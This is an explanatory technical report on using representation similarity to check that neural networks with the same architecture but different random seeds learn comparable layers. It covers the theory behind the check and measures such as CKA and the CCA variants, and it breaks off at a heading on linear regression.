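# Representation similarity as a sanity check for networks with the same architecture

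## What is being compared and what the check asks

Representation similarity is the degree to which two neural networks respond alike internally to the same inputs. Researchers calculate it from the values passed between layers, not from the networks' final answers. A common sanity check compares two networks that have the same architecture and training data and differ only in the random choices made in training. A given layer should represent inputs in much the same way in both. Researchers use this expectation to test similarity formulas and to look for faults in training.

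### Layers, activations and seeds

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a probability for each of several classes, such as "cat" or "truck". It computes these in stages called layers, which are made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). The output is the neuron's activation for that image. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the class probabilities. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the probabilities fit the labels on a large set of example images. The network's architecture is the number, size and type of its layers and the connections between them, but not the values of the weights.

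Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained one architecture four times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each time from different random starting weights. The four networks' top guesses were correct for 58.65%, 58.73%, 58.79% and 58.84% of the validation images. Networks could reach such similar accuracy using quite different features, so these scores don't show whether their internal layers are alike.

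The random choices in a run come from a generator that always produces the same output from the same starting number, called the seed. How much the seed controls varies between experiments. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models (networks that predict text) with seeds that set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Their software shuffles documents before it cuts them into training sequences, so a new seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) included 100 copies of the language model BERT that began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the seed of a final round of training. Because those copies share a starting point, one would expect them to end up closer together than networks trained from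 scratch.

To compare two networks, a researcher passes one fixed set of examples, the comparison inputs, through both and records the activations of a chosen layer. The result for each network is an activation matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. In the notation of Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a network with $L$ layers is a composition $f = f^{(L)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}$, and the activation matrix of layer $l$ is

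$$R = \left(f^{(l)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}\right)(X) \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times D}$$

for $N$ inputs $X$ and $D$ neurons. A thousand photographs and a layer of 4,096 neurons give a matrix of 1,000 by 4,096. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, produce a grid of numbers for each filter, and researchers can flatten the grids into one long row. A similarity measure is a formula that turns two activation matrices into a single number.

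The rows of the two matrices correspond, because row 17 belongs to the same photograph in both. The columns do not.

### Why neurons cannot be compared by position

Consider a network with one hidden layer, which computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j} a_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $w_j$ holds the weights into neuron $j$, $b_j$ is its constant, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function and $a_j$ holds the weights out of the neuron. Each neuron contributes one term to the sum. If neurons 1 and 2 trade places and take their incoming weights, constants and outgoing weights with them, the same terms appear in a different order and the sum does not change. The network gives the same output for every possible input.

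Deeper networks have the same property at every hidden layer. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) gives the general rule. Let $W_i$ be the weight matrix of layer $i$ and $P_i$ a permutation matrix that reorders that layer's neurons. Replacing each $W_i$ with $P_i^{T} W_i P_{i-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, provided that the inputs and final outputs keep their order. The filters of a convolutional layer can be reordered in the same way. The first layer in the classifiers of Li and colleagues has 96 filters, which allows about $10^{150}$ orderings, all with the same behaviour. Nothing in the architecture or the random starting weights favours one ordering over another.

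A small invented example shows what this does to a naive comparison. Network B below is network A with its two neurons swapped.

| Image | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Truck | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The two networks compute the same function, but neuron 1 in network A and neuron 1 in network B have a correlation of about −0.94 across the three images. Someone who compared the networks column by column would wrongly conclude that they do nearly opposite things.

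One remedy is to reorder the neurons of one network to match those of the other. This works only partly for separately trained networks. Li and colleagues found close counterparts for many neurons but none for others. Most similarity measures avoid the need to match neurons by using an idea from neuroscience.

### Comparing arrangements instead of units

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they wanted to compare a brain with a computer model of it. A brain scan records activity in thousands of small volumes of tissue, and nobody knows which volume corresponds to which of the model's artificial units. The same problem arises when comparing two people, or a person and a monkey. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed measuring how similar each system's responses to different stimuli are and comparing the pattern of similarities across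 systems, which doesn't require matching their units.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe the method geometrically in *Representational geometry*. Each neuron is one dimension of a space, and the activity pattern a stimulus evokes is a point in that space. The researcher records a pattern for every stimulus, then measures the distance between each pair of patterns, often as one minus their correlation. These distances form a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix, with a row and a column for every stimulus. The researcher then correlates the two systems' tables. Both tables list the same stimuli in the same order, so the researcher doesn't have to match neurons between the systems.

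In the example above, the straight-line distance in network A is 1 between cat and dog, about 3.6 between dog and truck, and about 4.2 between cat and truck. Network B has the same three distances, because swapping columns doesn't change the distances between rows. Comparing the networks by these distances therefore gives a perfect match, whereas comparing them position by position gave −0.94.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) applied this reasoning to comparing trained networks with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. Some measures work differently. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), for instance, finds the most correlated pairs of directions in two layers. Almost all of these measures ignore the order of the neurons.

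Two networks that behave the same can have different representations, even when the comparison ignores neuron order. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) constructed small networks that compute exactly the same function but whose arrangements of the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. One method is to add a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. The neuron has no effect on the output, but it adds a column to the activation matrix and so changes the distances between inputs. Expecting different seeds to produce similar layers therefore means assuming that training tends to find similar solutions, since matching behaviour does not guarantee similar layers.

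### The check

Kornblith and colleagues stated the check as a task of matching layers between two networks that have the same architecture but started from different random weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of the other should be the one at the same position. A similarity measure passes if this holds for most layers.

Ding and colleagues argue that a good measure should place corresponding layers of two networks with the same architecture but different seeds close together. They tested this by checking whether layer 7 of one model is nearer to layer 7 of the other than to distant layers of its own model. They also used the typical distance between seeds as a threshold, so a change to a layer counted as detectable only if it moved the layer further than a change of seed would. This typical distance, measured on healthy networks, is the seed baseline.

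Here, a healthy training run is one that performs as its recipe normally does, and a faulty run is one damaged by bad data, a code error, wrong settings or numerical instability. Van der Wal and colleagues studied fifty runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes, that included both kinds. They compared final accuracy on four tasks across the seeds of each size and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average. They flagged two runs, both of the largest model, which has 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). Only these two had sudden spikes in the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Their code, data and settings matched those of the other eight runs of that size, which points to instability.

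Healthy runs do not produce identical models. On two sets of test questions, models of the same size from different seeds agreed only moderately in their individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify the two outliers from accuracy and loss, without relying on similarity. If low similarity defined a faulty run, the check could never be wrong and would therefore be worthless.

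Unless stated otherwise, "same architecture" in this report also means the same training data, objective (the quantity that training optimizes) and training recipe, including settings such as the learning rate and number of steps. Two classifiers with identical layers, one trained on animals and the other on road signs, literally have the same architecture, but the check does not apply to them.

### Testing a measure and testing a network

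When several networks are known to be healthy, because their accuracy is normal and their training ran smoothly, the check tests the similarity measure. If the measure rates corresponding layers as unrelated, it is responding to differences that do not matter. Ding and colleagues call this a lack of specificity, a term they take from statistical testing. A specific measure does not react to unimportant changes or noise.

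Benchmarks still use groups of networks that differ only in random seed, though some no longer assume that all members of a group are equally alike. Representational similarity has no general ground truth, so *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, bases some of its tests on the networks' predictions. One test checks whether, across all pairs of networks in a seed group, larger differences in accuracy go with lower measured similarity. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) applies these tests to a newer family of measures.

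Once there is some reason to trust the measure, the same comparison can test the network. If the layers of a new run score well below the seed baseline, the run is worth inspecting even if its accuracy seems normal. Kornblith (2019) argued for this kind of use in a talk at a workshop on debugging machine learning models, reporting that CKA can expose "network pathology that is not evident from test accuracy alone". The example in the accompanying paper compared layers within a single, very deep image classifier, without a second seed. More than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, so the extra depth was contributing almost nothing. Test accuracy had also dropped, but accuracy alone did not show where in the network the problem was.

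Researchers also compare networks trained from different seeds to find out whether a result depends on one lucky run. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), a study of how language models relate to brain activity, trained ten copies of each of three models and correlated each layer's dissimilarity matrices across all 45 pairs of copies.

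Both uses rely on the same score, and a low score can have several causes that cannot be distinguished from the score alone. Suppose that layer 5 of two classifiers scores 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure may be reacting to harmless differences, or there may be too few comparison inputs. One of the runs may be faulty, but the score does not identify which one. Or both networks may be healthy and have learned different things at that layer, in which case the expectation behind the check is wrong.

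This problem has arisen in practice. Before 2019, studies by Raghu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues had suggested that the middle layers of networks from different seeds have little in common. Kornblith and colleagues argued, with good reason, that this result reflected a defect in the measures rather than a real difference between the networks. On the same ten image classifiers, CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while no CCA-based measure did better than 15.1%. A correspondence that one measure recovers so reliably must exist in the networks, so the other measures failed to detect it.

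More runs help in a similar way. If a measure scores runs A and B as similar to each other but different from run C, then C is the odd one out, and the measure can at least recognise a match. Evidence that doesn't depend on the measure helps more. Ding and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations (linear probing) and found that accuracy depended strongly on the layer's depth and only weakly on the seed. This gave them a reason to fault a measure that put two seeds further apart than two distant layers.

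High scores call for the same caution. A measure that gave every pair of matrices a similarity of 1 would never detect a faulty run. It would fail the matching task, because it could not pick out the right layer if it rated all layers as equally similar. But a measure that responds only to a few prominent features of a layer could pass, because those features may be enough to identify the layer.

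## Why networks with the same architecture should learn similar layers

Theiss and colleagues constructed pairs of networks that compute the same function but represent their inputs differently, so computing the same function doesn't guarantee similar layers. Networks learn similar layers partly because the same data and objective require them to draw the same distinctions, and partly because training tends to pick similar solutions from the many that would work. Mathematical results support both explanations, though real networks only roughly meet the conditions those results assume.

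### What equal outputs imply

A classifier lowers its loss by telling cats from trucks, and it can do this only if its last hidden layer (the one just before the output) keeps them apart. For this layer there is an exact result. Most classifiers, and most language models choosing the next piece of text, calculate the probability of class $y$ for input $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x) \cdot g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(f(x) \cdot g(y')\right)},$$

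where $f(x)$ holds the $M$ activations of the last hidden layer and $g(y)$ holds the output weights of class $y$. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. Results of this kind are called identifiability theorems.

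The proof is short. Dividing the probability of class $a$ by that of class $b$ cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \left(g(a) - g(b)\right) \cdot f(x).$$

A second model with the same probabilities, but its own $f'$ and $g'$, must have the same value on the right-hand side. Each pair of classes gives one such equation. Suppose the difference vectors $g(a) - g(b)$ for $M$ pairs are linearly independent in both models, and let them be the columns of a matrix $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. Then $L^{\top} f(x) = L'^{\top} f'(x)$, and inverting $L^{\top}$ gives $f(x) = A f'(x)$ with the same matrix $A$ for every input. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a similar result in which the map may also include a constant shift.

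The need for $M$ independent differences is called the diversity condition, and it requires at least $M + 1$ classes. Language models meet it easily. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chooses among about 50,000 pieces of text, far more than the number of neurons in its last layer. Image classifiers often have too few classes. The networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 64 neurons in the last hidden layer. Ten classes give only nine independent differences, so equal outputs fix nine weighted sums of the 64 activations, but the activations can otherwise differ between networks.

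Even where the condition holds, a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so two inputs that are close together in one network may be far apart in the other. CCA would still give a perfect score, because it doesn't depend on how much variance each direction has, but CKA could give a low one.

The theorem also assumes perfect agreement between outputs, which finite training never produces. To test how close real training comes, Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images. The linear similarity of the pairs rose with training time, amount of data and number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. They also compared four released versions of GPT-2. The last layers were much more alike than the three earlier layers they examined, as expected if the output constrains the last layer most directly. However,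 the four versions differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed.

Earlier layers are harder to treat because several nonlinear steps separate them from the output. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, found a condition under which they too must nearly agree. Suppose that all fully trained copies of a network compute the same outputs, and that the layers after the chosen one change small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$ in either direction. The chosen layers of two copies then match, after a rotation, reflection or shift, to within

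$$\varepsilon = c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\; \Delta,$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, $L$ is zero and so is the error. The reason is that distances in the hidden layer then equal distances in the output, which both copies share. The guarantee weakens quickly, though. The square root is already 0.14 at $L = 0.01$ and 0.46 at $L = 0.1$. A classifier's later layers probably distort distances far more than this, since their job is to bring images of one class together.

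The measured agreement between real networks is better evidence than the bound. Nelson and colleagues fitted the activations of one network to those of another trained independently, then divided the average error by the diameter of the space the activations occupy. For two language models with 160 million parameters, the error was 0.150 after the best rotation and rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. For two image classifiers, it was 0.206 and 0.175. The linear map, which also allows arbitrary stretching, fit only a little better, so most of the difference that a linear map can remove is a difference of orientation.

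### When outputs are only nearly equal

Networks trained from different seeds have similar but not equal outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee nearly equivalent layers when outputs are compared in the usual way, by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average difference between two models' log probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities, so improbable classes hardly affect it. If one network gives "truck" a probability of one in a million for a photograph of a cat, and another gives it one in a billion, the divergence barely changes. But the log probabilities differ by about 6.9, and the proof above depends on the log probabilities of all the classes.

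Nielsen and colleagues used this gap to build a counterexample. In their first model, the inputs of each class form a cluster near that class's output vector. The second model has the same clusters and vectors but assigns them to different classes, so neighbouring classes in the first model may not be neighbours in the second. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident without moving the clusters. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA correlation between the layers never exceeded 0.001.

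Something similar happened in ordinary training when Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two neurons in the last hidden layer. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean CCA correlation was 0.55. Two neurons leave little room for each class to be near all the classes it resembles, so this example probably exaggerates the problem for layers of normal width. The outputs of the two runs also differed considerably, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the runs show only that nearly equal performance does not guarantee similar layers. The evidence that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee them either comes from the constructed pair.

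A stricter comparison of outputs can guarantee that the last layers are similar. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance based on how much the differences in log probability vary across inputs and classes. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, a measure of dissimilarity between the last layers after a linear adjustment is at most $2M\varepsilon$. With $M = 64$ neurons, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 1/128 for the bound to exclude anything, and the networks trained on CIFAR-10 were not close enough for it to apply.

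### How training narrows the choice

Because outputs only partly determine a network's hidden activations, the agreement between seeds must come partly from training. For example, a network with one input and one linear hidden neuron multiplies the input by $w$ and then by $v$. If the task requires $vw = 1$, the weights $w = v = 1$ solve it, and so do $w = 100$ and $v = 0.01$, but the neuron's activations are 100 times larger in the second case. In a layer with many neurons, different directions can grow or shrink by different amounts, and this changes which inputs lie close together.

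Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution for networks with two linear layers. Networks that compute the same function can arrange the training inputs in almost any way in the hidden layer, and the paper gives an example whose weights place them in the shape of an elephant. Braun, Grant and Saxe also took a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image.

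Small weights remove most of this freedom. In the one-neuron example, $w^2 + v^2$ is 2 for the first solution and about 10,000 for the second. For a full two-layer linear network, Braun and colleagues proved that all solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same table of similarities between inputs. With one input per row of $X$, the table is

$$X V S V^{\top} X^{\top},$$

where $V$ holds the input directions that the task uses and $S$ holds how strongly each affects the output. Both come from the training data alone. The hidden layers of two such solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

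Many training recipes explicitly penalize large weights. Small weights also make a network less sensitive to errors in its parameters. If each weight in the example receives an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the output, for an input of 1, is $\sigma^2(w^2 + v^2) + \sigma^4$. Braun and colleagues proved a general version, in which the solutions most robust to parameter noise also have a unique similarity table. Robustness to input noise and low error on new data did not guarantee a unique table, so two networks could both generalize as well as possible and still have unrelated hidden layers. These theorems do not establish which solution training will reach, but Braun and colleagues cite other work suggesting that gradient descent favours solutions with small weights.

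Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns some directions in the data faster than others. In a linear model, each step multiplies the remaining error along a principal component of the inputs by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the variance along that component. With $\eta = 0.5$, ten steps reduce the error to 0.1% of its starting value where the variance is 1, but only to 95% where the variance is 0.01. Two networks trained on the same data therefore learn the same directions first, and if training stops early, they leave the same low-variance directions mostly unlearned. The calculation is exact only for linear models, but Kornblith and colleagues found a corresponding pattern in trained image classifiers, where the largest principal components of an intermediate layer were similar in two networks with different starting weights.

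Researchers often draw a network's starting weights from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, so any rotation of a set of starting weights is as probable as the original. Kornblith and colleagues point out that applying a fixed rotation to a layer's activations would therefore leave the distribution of training paths unchanged, whereas stretching them would not. Since a layer's orientation depends on the random seed, a similarity measure should ignore it. However, this symmetry applies to the distribution of possible runs and does not imply that any two runs learn the same representation up to rotation.

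### Width

As layers get wider, chance matters less. For a layer of $D$ neurons, the average product of the activations for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$\hat{k}(x, x') = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \sigma(w_i \cdot x)\, \sigma(w_i \cdot x').$$

Suppose the neurons of two networks are drawn independently from the same distribution of weights. By the law of large numbers, both averages then approach the same value as $D$ grows, even if no neuron has a counterpart in the other network. Two layers that give the same value for every pair of inputs can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

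This argument covers the first layer. The second layer's inputs differ by a rotation between networks, so its weights cannot follow the same distribution in both. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, observed that in trained image classifiers the next layer's weights rotate along with their inputs. If this holds at every layer, the argument extends to the whole network, and in the limit of infinite width the networks differ only by rotations. The assumption held approximately in their experiments, but they did not derive it from training, so the model accounts for the agreement without proving that it must occur.

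Real networks have finite width. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) calculated in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* that the variation between random starts shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves the variation. They also found that the variation can build up from one layer to the next, which may be one reason later layers agree less.

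Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, looked for the width at which networks start to behave as if they were infinitely wide. Networks needed about 128 channels (filters per layer) on a set of five million small images and about 512 on ImageNet, while a language model trained on Wikipedia text needed about 4,000 neurons per layer. Practitioners use all of these widths. Both the loss and the layers' similarity tables converged. Vyas and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rates so that very wide networks keep learning new features, and they did not see the same consistency under another common scaling. On the harder tasks, the narrower networks drifted away from the wider ones as training went on.

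Networks with more conventional training also learn more similar representations as they get wider. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five classifiers on CIFAR-10, each group with a different number of filters, and found that the wider groups agreed much more closely by a weighted form of CCA. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between seeds approached 1 as width increased, and that it levelled off at fewer channels in early layers than in later ones. Two healthy narrow networks should therefore score lower than two healthy wide ones, so a seed baseline measured at one width will not suit another. Block structure, a long stretch of nearly identical layers that appears in some very large networks, is an exception.

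### Learning order, noise and sample size

Networks from different seeds also tend to learn the same examples at the same time. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained 27 copies of one classifier on ImageNet and recorded, after each pass through the data, what fraction of the copies classified each image correctly. On most images, nearly all or nearly none of the copies were right, whereas with independent errors at 60% accuracy, about 60% of them would be right on a typical image. As training continued, images moved from the group that nearly no copies classified correctly to the group that nearly all did. The same happened with 20 copies of another classifier on CIFAR-100, a set with 100 classes, and with 100 copies of a text classifier. The networks learned examples in the same order even when groups of them trained on different random parts of the data.

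The shared learning order disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels and when they used some artificial image sets designed for the purpose. AdaBoost, a learning method that combines many simple classifiers, learned a standard image set in a different order from the neural networks. The shared order thus seems to depend on both natural data and the use of a neural network. It concerns the networks' outputs, so it only indirectly supports the expectation that their layers are similar.

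Morcos and colleagues compared the layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10, five with the true labels and five with a single shared set of random labels. They trained every network until it had almost no training error. Early layers were equally similar in both groups. In later layers, the networks with random labels were less similar to one another than the networks with true labels were. They differed from one another as much as they differed from the networks with true labels. These networks shared an architecture, a training set and an objective, but because no pattern linked images to labels, they could memorize the labels in many ways.

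Most real data lies between these extremes. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, varied the amount of noise and calculated its effect exactly for a two-layer linear network. Each target in their model is a fixed linear function of the input plus random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, $\text{SNR}$, is the variance of that function's weights divided by the variance of the noise, and $\alpha$ is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. Two networks train on separate data sets from the same source, starting from small weights. The correlation between what their hidden layers learn is

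$$\rho = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}}, & \alpha > 1, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha\, \text{SNR}}{\text{SNR} + \frac{1}{1 - \alpha}}, & \alpha < 1. \end{cases}$$

The formula gives these values:

| Examples per input dimension | SNR of 1 | SNR of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Reducing noise always improves agreement, but adding data can make it worse. Agreement vanishes at the interpolation threshold, where the number of examples equals the number of input dimensions. There the network has just enough freedom to fit every example, including its noise. The training data hardly vary along some directions, and fitting the noise along them takes very large weights, which differ from one data set to the other.

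Umar and Laio found a similar pattern in nonlinear networks. They replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained pairs of image classifiers on separate parts of the dataset. They checked how well an image's nearest neighbours in one network's last hidden layer predicted its neighbours in the other's. Agreement fell as label noise increased and was lowest near the interpolation threshold, but it did not drop to zero.

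The networks in these pairs were trained on different data and, in the CIFAR-10 experiment, started from the same weights. Networks that differ only in seed start from different weights but have the same data, including its noise. In the linear model, two networks with the same data would learn the same thing, so the dip at the threshold may be much smaller between seeds. But the shuffled-label experiment shows that shared noise can also reduce agreement.

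Umar and Laio also found groups of networks with equal test error but different levels of agreement. Morcos and colleagues had reported a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and the distance between networks, but they varied only the width. Agreement between seeds therefore can't generally replace measuring accuracy.

### Which parts of a layer should agree

Braun and colleagues divide the directions in a network's input into those that affect the correct answer, those that vary in the training data without affecting it, and those that never vary in the training data. A solution with the smallest possible weights responds only to the directions that affect the answer. Other solutions can carry the remaining directions into the hidden layer in almost any form, provided that later weights cancel their effect. Real networks start from random weights and seldom reach the smallest solution,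 so their hidden layers probably still respond to some of these directions, in ways that differ by seed. Directions that never vary in the training data cause no disagreement between networks compared on similar images, but they can if the comparison inputs come from a different source.

Networks trained from different seeds may share only a small part of a layer's representation. Kornblith and colleagues took the principal components of a layer in one network and tested whether the second network's similarity matrix acted on them in the same way. It did only for the largest components. The last hidden layer had 64 neurons, but the shared part had about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of classes and close to the nine that would have to match if the two networks gave equal outputs. Earlier layers also shared far fewer dimensions than they had neurons.

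Morcos and colleagues found a similar split within single training runs. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least settled kept changing. Many directions were still moving after the network's accuracy had levelled off, so their final values are unlikely to matter much for the task.

Two healthy networks should therefore share the directions that carry most of a layer's variance and matter to the task, and the distances between inputs that those directions determine. They can differ in the layer's orientation, in its many minor directions, and in individual neurons, which are separate random draws in the model of Guth and colleagues. A measure that weights every direction equally will mostly record differences that don't matter. In a layer like the one with 64 neurons, the minor directions outnumber the shared ones by about five to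 one.

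## How the similarity of two layers is calculated

The common similarity measures differ mainly in which changes to a layer leave the score unchanged. Nearly all are unaffected by rotating the activations, and most are unaffected by scaling them uniformly. Some are also unaffected by any stretching or mixing of directions that a later layer could undo.

### Preparing the matrices

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation matrices of two layers for the same $N$ comparison inputs, with $D_X$ and $D_Y$ columns. Researchers first center each column by subtracting its mean, so adding a constant to a neuron's activations has no effect. Ding and colleagues then divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This removes differences in overall scale.

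None of the formulas below can correct for a poor choice of inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared representations of speech with the known acoustic distances between vowels in fifteen languages. Trained speech models beat simple frequency-based features by 0.0545. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many, moved that gap by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of vowels had almost no effect. The study compared different kinds of model rather than different seeds, so the size of the effect may not carry over to networks with the same architecture. Even so, scores from different sets of inputs can't safely be compared.

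The following made-up layers have two neurons each and four inputs:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \\ 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$Z$ is $X$ with its second column tripled. The inputs lie at the corners of a square in $X$ and of a long diamond in $Z$. Every column already has a mean of zero. Most of the scores below need only three small matrices:

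$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^\top Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 18 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA finds the weighted sum of $X$'s neurons and the weighted sum of $Y$'s neurons that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds another such pair, in which each sum must be uncorrelated with the sums already found in its own layer, and continues until there is one pair for every neuron in the narrower layer. The strength of the $i$-th pair is the canonical correlation

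$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\, v_i} \operatorname{corr}(X w_i,\, Y v_i).$$

A computer can find all the correlations at once. It first whitens each layer, which means rescaling the principal components so that they all have the same variance:

$$Q_X = X (X^\top X)^{-1/2}, \qquad Q_Y = Y (Y^\top Y)^{-1/2}.$$

It then calculates the singular value decomposition of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$. This decomposition writes a matrix as a rotation, a stretch along separate axes and another rotation, and the stretch factors are called singular values. The singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$ are the canonical correlations. To get a single score, researchers take either their mean or the mean of their squares,

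$$\bar\rho_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_i \rho_i, \qquad R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_i \rho_i^2 = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2}{D},$$

where $D$ is the width of the narrower layer.

In the example, whitening divides each column by its length. The columns of $X$ both have length $\sqrt{2}$, and those of $Z$ have lengths $\sqrt{2}$ and $3\sqrt{2}$, so the two whitened matrices are identical. Both correlations are 1, and CCA gives the layers a perfect score.

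Multiplying $X$ by any invertible matrix $A$ doesn't change the result of CCA. The multiplication mixes and stretches the neurons, but any weighted sum of the old neurons is still a weighted sum of the new ones. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (*SVCCA*, 2017) considered this an advantage. They treated each neuron as the list of its responses to all the inputs, and a layer as the space of all weighted sums of those lists. If the next layer multiplies its input by weights $W$, replacing $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ cancels the change exactly, so the network's output stays the same.

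Kornblith and colleagues objected that a measure that ignores the scale of each direction cannot capture the distances between inputs. These distances are similar across seeds and have practical uses. For example, style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting, relies on distances between a network's activations. Kornblith and colleagues found this problem in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers alternate between two kinds of sublayer, whose neurons differ in scale in a way that recurs across seeds. The CKA scores showed this alternation in the rescaled activations, but the CCA scores were exactly the same before and after the rescaling.

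### Giving less weight to minor directions

Whitening also magnifies noise. If one component has a ten-thousandth of another's variance, whitening enlarges it 100-fold relative to the other, and CCA then gives the two equal weight. Researchers have proposed two main corrections.

Raghu and colleagues' singular vector CCA (SVCCA) drops each layer's smallest principal components, keeping just enough to explain 99% of the variance, then applies CCA and averages the correlations. Removing minor directions seems to do little harm to the network. In an image classifier with a layer of 512 neurons, Raghu and colleagues kept only the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest in a comparison of two seeds, and accuracy hardly fell. But SVCCA weights all the directions it keeps equally, and 99% of the variance may include many minor ones. An invertible linear map applied to a layer leaves the score unchanged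 only if it doesn't push a component across the cutoff.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), proposed by Morcos and colleagues, keeps all the directions but replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

$$\rho_{\text{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |h_i \cdot x_j|.$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$, and $h_i$ is the weighted sum $Xw_i$ from the $i$-th pair, scaled to length 1. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the neurons' activity. Morcos and colleagues tested the measures on artificial layers that had some directions in common and some unrelated noise. As they added noise directions, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared part. SVCCA did better, and the projection-weighted mean hardly changed.

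The PWCCA weights come only from $X$, so swapping the two layers can change the score. PWCCA is also the only measure here that is affected by rotation, because it sums absolute values over neurons. If a rotation spreads a direction from one neuron evenly over two, the direction's weight rises by about 41%. Reordering the neurons has no effect.

### Linear regression

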